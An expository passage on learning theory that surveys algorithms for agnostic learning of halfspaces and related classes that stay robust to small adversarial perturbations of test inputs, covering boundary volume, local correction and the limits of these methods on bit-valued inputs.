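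Isotropy rules out two coordinates that always agree, because their difference would have variance 0. Under an isotropic log-concave distribution, the projection of a random input onto any direction falls in a given interval of length s with probability at most s. The input therefore lies within r of any given hyperplane with probability at most 2r, or 0.8r if the distribution is Gaussian. The results below use this bound much as the results on bits use the log-Lipschitz condition.

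Most of the results on bits assumed that a true rule from the class labels every example. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and allows arbitrary labels. The learner must output, with high probability, a hypothesis with error at most opt + ε, where opt is the smallest error of any rule in the class. If the best halfspace mislabels 5% of inputs and ε = 0.01, the hypothesis may mislabel up to 6%.

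### Boundary volume and the two risks

The boundary volume of a rule at radius r is the probability that a random input lies within distance r of a point to which the rule gives a different label. Diochnos and colleagues call this quantity prediction change. It does not depend on the correct labels, so a learner also has to control the classification error.

An attacker defeats a hypothesis h on an input x with label y if some point in the ball of radius r around x gets an output other than y. This happens exactly when h(x) is wrong or h changes its output within the ball. The constant-in-the-ball risk, which papers on continuous inputs call robust risk, is therefore at least the larger of the classification error and the boundary volume, and at most their sum.

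The exact-in-the-ball risk is defined relative to a true rule c. If h(x) = c(x) and neither rule changes its output within the ball, the two agree on the whole ball. So this risk is at most the error of h plus the boundary volumes of h and c. A hypothesis with small error and small boundary volume has small risk under both definitions if the true rule also has small boundary volume.

### When some rule fits the labels

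Robust learning is easy if a box labels every example correctly. The learner outputs the smallest box that contains all the positive examples, which is the continuous version of elimination. The textbook analysis gives error at most ε with probability 1 − δ from (2d/ε)·ln(2d/δ) examples, or about 20,000 for d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Under Gaussian inputs, every box has boundary volume at most of order r·√(log d), so the learner needs no extra step to make its output robust. Halfspaces work the same way, because linear programming finds a halfspace that fits the sample, and any halfspace has boundary volume at most 2r.

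A few wrong labels can make both methods fail. One mislabelled positive example far from the true box expands the learned box to include it, and linear programming finds no solution if no halfspace fits all the examples. Agnostic algorithms address this problem.

### Why an accurate polynomial can be fragile

Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, describe the standard agnostic method, which Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio introduced. The learner finds the polynomial p of degree at most k that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample. It then picks a threshold t and outputs 1 wherever p(x) > t.

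This works because, if the labels are 0 and 1 and t is chosen at random between 0 and 1, the chance that the thresholded rule mislabels an example is at most |p(x) − y|. So if some polynomial of degree k is within ε, on average, of the best rule in the class, the learner's error is at most about opt + ε. For halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, a degree of Õ(1/ε²) is enough, where Õ hides logarithmic factors, and the running time is d^Õ(1/ε²). These running times are useful for comparing problems, but the algorithm is impractical even for moderate values of d and ε. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, a polynomial of degree 100 already has about 10⁵⁹ coefficients.

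The output is the sign of a polynomial, which can have a much larger boundary volume than a halfspace. For example, the attacker can change the output of the rule that outputs 1 when x₁x₂⋯x₁₀₀ is positive by pushing any one coordinate across zero. Under Gaussian inputs, this rule's boundary volume at r = 0.01 is 0.55, the probability that at least one coordinate lies within 0.01 of zero. For a halfspace, it is at most 0.008. The rule is a continuous analogue of a parity function. Nobody has shown that regression would output something this bad when a halfspace fits well, but the standard analysis does not rule it out.

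One solution is proper learning, since the learner must output a halfspace, which has a small boundary volume. For Gaussian inputs, the running time of the best proper agnostic learner known in 2025 had an exponent of order 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². For general subgaussian log-concave inputs, no proper agnostic learner was known to run in less than exponential time in d.

### Repairing the polynomial for halfspaces

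In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan give an algorithm that keeps the polynomial and makes it robust under any subgaussian, isotropic, log-concave distribution.

It replaces the attacker with random noise, whose effect is easier to measure. For a rule g, let φ(x) be the probability that g's output changes when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10r to each coordinate of x. The average of φ is the noise sensitivity of g. A point x is isolated if φ(x) is large, meaning that g labels it differently from most of its surroundings.

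The regression then has two extra constraints. One limits the average of |p(x) − p(x + step)| to 100r + ε. The other limits how often this quantity is large at a single point, so that few points are isolated. Both constraints are convex in the coefficients of p, so the problem is still a convex program. Good polynomials satisfy both constraints because halfspaces do. A halfspace has noise sensitivity at most 60r and no isolated points, since a random step crosses the boundary at most half the time.

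Next, the algorithm must turn p into a rule with outputs 0 and 1. A random threshold gives the right error, noise sensitivity and isolation on average, but there may be no single threshold that achieves all three. Because there are three averages to match, Carathéodory's theorem implies that a weighted mixture of four thresholds can reproduce them. The algorithm makes this mixture deterministic by cutting the input space into four regions along a random direction and using one threshold in each. The number of regions must stay small because every cut adds boundary.

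The last step is a local correction. To label x, the algorithm estimates φ(x) and reverses the output if the estimate exceeds 0.8. This flips only the labels of isolated points.

Suppose the estimate of φ(x) is at most 0.1, and let x′ be any point within r of x. Because r is small compared with 10r, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.05 between a random step from x and one from x′. With 0.01 added for estimation error, a random step from x′ lands on a label other than g(x) with probability at most 0.16. If g(x′) = g(x), the correction keeps the label of x′. If g(x′) ≠ g(x), then φ(x′) is at least 0.84, so the correction reverses the label. In both cases, x′ ends up with the label of x. The estimate also lets a user check a single input without searching for attacks.

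The algorithm runs in time d^Õ(1/ε²) and has error at most opt + O(ε). This running time is the same as for ordinary regression and, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, the best possible for a statistical-query algorithm. The informal statement of the main theorem gives a boundary volume of O(r), but the formal theorem gives O(r + ε), which stays at order ε when r is much smaller than ε. To reach order r, the learner has to set ε = r, which raises the exponent to about 1/r².

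Multiplying out the constants in the proof gives a boundary volume of about 2,000r plus a term of order ε, so the bound is trivial for r above 0.0005. The theorem also assumes ε ≥ d^(−1/7), so ε = 0.1 requires d, the number of inputs, to be at least ten million.

### Beyond halfspaces

Local correction fails even for an intersection of two halfspaces, such as the band between two parallel hyperplanes r/100 apart. A random step with standard deviation 10r leaves the band more than 99.9% of the time, so every point in the band is isolated and the correction erases the band. When r is much larger than ε, the band can contain more than an ε fraction of the inputs, and erasing it would then push the learner's error above ε.

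*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) replaces the correction with a different method and covers every rule with a finite boundary ratio. A rule has boundary ratio K if its boundary volume is at most Kr for every radius r > 0. Under Gaussian inputs, the algorithm's output has error at most opt_K + ε, where opt_K is the error of the best rule with boundary ratio K. The output's boundary volume is O(Kr), without the extra ε.

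The obvious approach is to limit how much p varies over the ball around each input, but computing that variation is NP-hard in the worst case. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one auxiliary coordinate a. Q(x, 0) is the prediction. For positive a, Q(x, a) should be an upper bound on the predictions within distance a of x, and Q(x, −a) a lower bound. The sample contains labels but no distances to the boundary, so nothing in the data fixes these values directly. A self-consistency condition supplies what is missing:

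‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a.

In words, raising a increases Q at least as fast as moving x in any direction can change it. Suppose y is within r of x. Along the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), a falls by r while the first coordinate moves by at most r, so Q cannot increase, and Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument along the line from (x, −r) to (y, 0) gives Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0). Every prediction in the ball therefore lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r), and a threshold outside this interval gives every point in the ball the same label.

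For the halfspace x₁ ≥ 0, a suitable function is Q(x, a) = Φ((x₁ + a)/0.1), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Q satisfies the condition with equality. With r = 0.05, the interval at x₁ = 0 runs from 0.31 to 0.69, and a random threshold falls inside it with probability 0.38. At x₁ = 0.3 the interval has length 0.006. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, the length is 0.04, almost exactly the boundary volume of the halfspace.

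The algorithm minimises the average of |Q(x, 0) − y| while keeping the average interval length at O(Kr). The proof does not show that an accurate polynomial can satisfy the self-consistency condition at every point, so the program allows a tiny average violation. The algorithm then averages Q over Gaussian noise, which turns the small average violation into a bound that holds around all but a few inputs. The final rule is a mixture of three thresholds, spread over parallel strips. Lange and colleagues credit the idea of the extra coordinate to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

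The running time is d to the power

Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

The K²/ε² term in the exponent comes from agnostic learning without any robustness. The other term arises because the permitted violation must shrink exponentially as r grows, which takes a polynomial of higher degree. This second term disappears when r is at most of order ε/K. The boundary guarantee is trivial for r above 1/K, so we can assume r ≤ 1/K, and the exponent is then at most Õ(K²/ε⁴). Setting ε = Kr gives a robust risk of at most opt_K + O(Kr) in time d^Õ(1/r²).

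The table gives the results of Lange and colleagues for several classes under Gaussian inputs. The running times hold for any radius, and the lower bounds apply to statistical-query algorithms for agnostic learning, with or without robustness.

| Class | Boundary ratio K | Running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules of ratio K | K | d^Õ(K²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(K²/ε²) |
| Axis-aligned boxes | O(√log d) | d^Õ(log d/ε⁴) | d^Ω(log(1/ε)) |
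| Intersections of m halfspaces | O(√log m) | d^Õ(log m/ε⁴) | d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Boolean functions of m halfspaces | O(m) | d^Õ(m²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(m²/ε²) |

Decision lists with m threshold tests belong in the last row. Their boundary is contained in the union of m hyperplanes, and an input is within distance r of any given hyperplane with probability at most 0.8r, so K is at most 0.8m.

For a box, the true ratio is far smaller than the 1.6d that the same count would give. A box in many dimensions can have substantial probability only if its faces lie far from the centre, where inputs are rare. With d = 1,000, a cube that contains half of all inputs has its faces at ±3.4, and its boundary volume is about 2.5r for small r, only three times that of a halfspace through the origin.

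The upper and lower bounds for intersections of halfspaces nearly match in their dependence on m, but the gap for boxes is large. At a fixed ε, the algorithm for boxes takes superpolynomial time, d^Õ(log d), while the lower bound does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

The cuts between strips alone contribute up to 19r to the proof's estimate of the boundary volume, so the theorem's guarantee is trivial for r above about 0.05. For Gaussian inputs there is now another approach. Lange and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Tikhonov and Vasilyan, who properly learn Boolean functions of m halfspaces with d raised to a power of order m²·log(1/ε)/ε², plus terms that do not affect this power. A proper hypothesis is automatically robust, but its error is guaranteed only relative to the best rule in that class, not the best rule of ratio K.

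Learning the full class of ratio K requires some assumption on the distribution. Lange and colleagues give the example of inputs drawn uniformly from an exponentially large error-correcting code. The code's members are far apart, so any labelling of them is robust. A learner therefore cannot infer one member's label from the others, and may need exponentially many examples. Lange and colleagues also extend their theorem from Gaussian to isotropic, strongly log-concave distributions, where U curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic, but the extension depends on an approximation theorem that Bizeul and Klartag have only announced.

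### Another meaning of "robust"

Many recent papers on learning halfspaces use "robust" to mean tolerant of wrong labels in the training data, not of altered test inputs. One example is *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026). A multi-index model is a rule that depends on the input only through a few directions, such as an intersection of two halfspaces. For a single halfspace under any log-concave distribution, the paper gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε and has error Õ(opt) + ε, even if an adversary chose which labels to corrupt. This is much faster than d^Õ(1/ε²), but the guarantee is weaker than opt + ε.

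Such a guarantee gives no protection against evasion attacks unless the hypothesis has a simple form. For example, suppose we reverse the output of an accurate halfspace on thin parallel slabs, each 2rε wide and spaced 2r apart. The slabs contain only about an ε fraction of the inputs, so the error rises by at most about ε. Yet every point is now within r of a point with a different label, so the boundary volume is 1. If a paper's definition of risk does not let anyone change x after training, its result is about noisy data rather than evasion attacks.

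### What does not carry over to bit flips

Both theorems cover only attacks smaller than a single bit flip. If bits take the values −1 and +1, a uniform bit has variance 1, like a Gaussian coordinate, and one flip moves the input a distance of 2, while the theorems assume a radius of at most 1. Attackers this limited can rarely push an input across the true boundary, whereas the lower bound of 2^(κρ) examples on bits comes from attackers who can do so for most inputs.

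The boundary ratio also varies among halfspaces over bits. Under Gaussian inputs, all halfspaces through the origin have the same boundary volume, because the distribution is the same in every direction. Under uniform bits, flipping one bit can change the output of the rule x₁ on every input, but can change the majority of 1,023 variables on only 5% of inputs.

The proofs also need distributions that spread their probability evenly in every direction, but a single bit puts all its probability on two points. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues note that the geometric tools behind nearly all fast algorithms for continuous inputs fail on the hypercube, and they needed a different method for halfspaces with corrupted training data. It is still open whether halfspaces over bits can be learned efficiently against log n flips.

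Both robust algorithms use Gaussian noise, which has no direct meaning on bits either. Kou and Meka instead flip each bit independently with probability σ. Under any subgaussian distribution, their learner competes with the best halfspace on inputs altered in this way, and it runs in time n^poly(1/(σε)). The noise only makes the benchmark easier to match, and the learner's own hypothesis has no guarantee on altered inputs.

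Random flips also model an attacker poorly. With n = 1,000 and σ = 1%, about ten bits change per input. If the inputs are uniform, they stay uniform after the flips, so an altered input satisfies a given 20-variable conjunction with probability about one in a million, the same as an unaltered input. An attacker who chooses which ten bits to flip can make the conjunction true for 59% of inputs.
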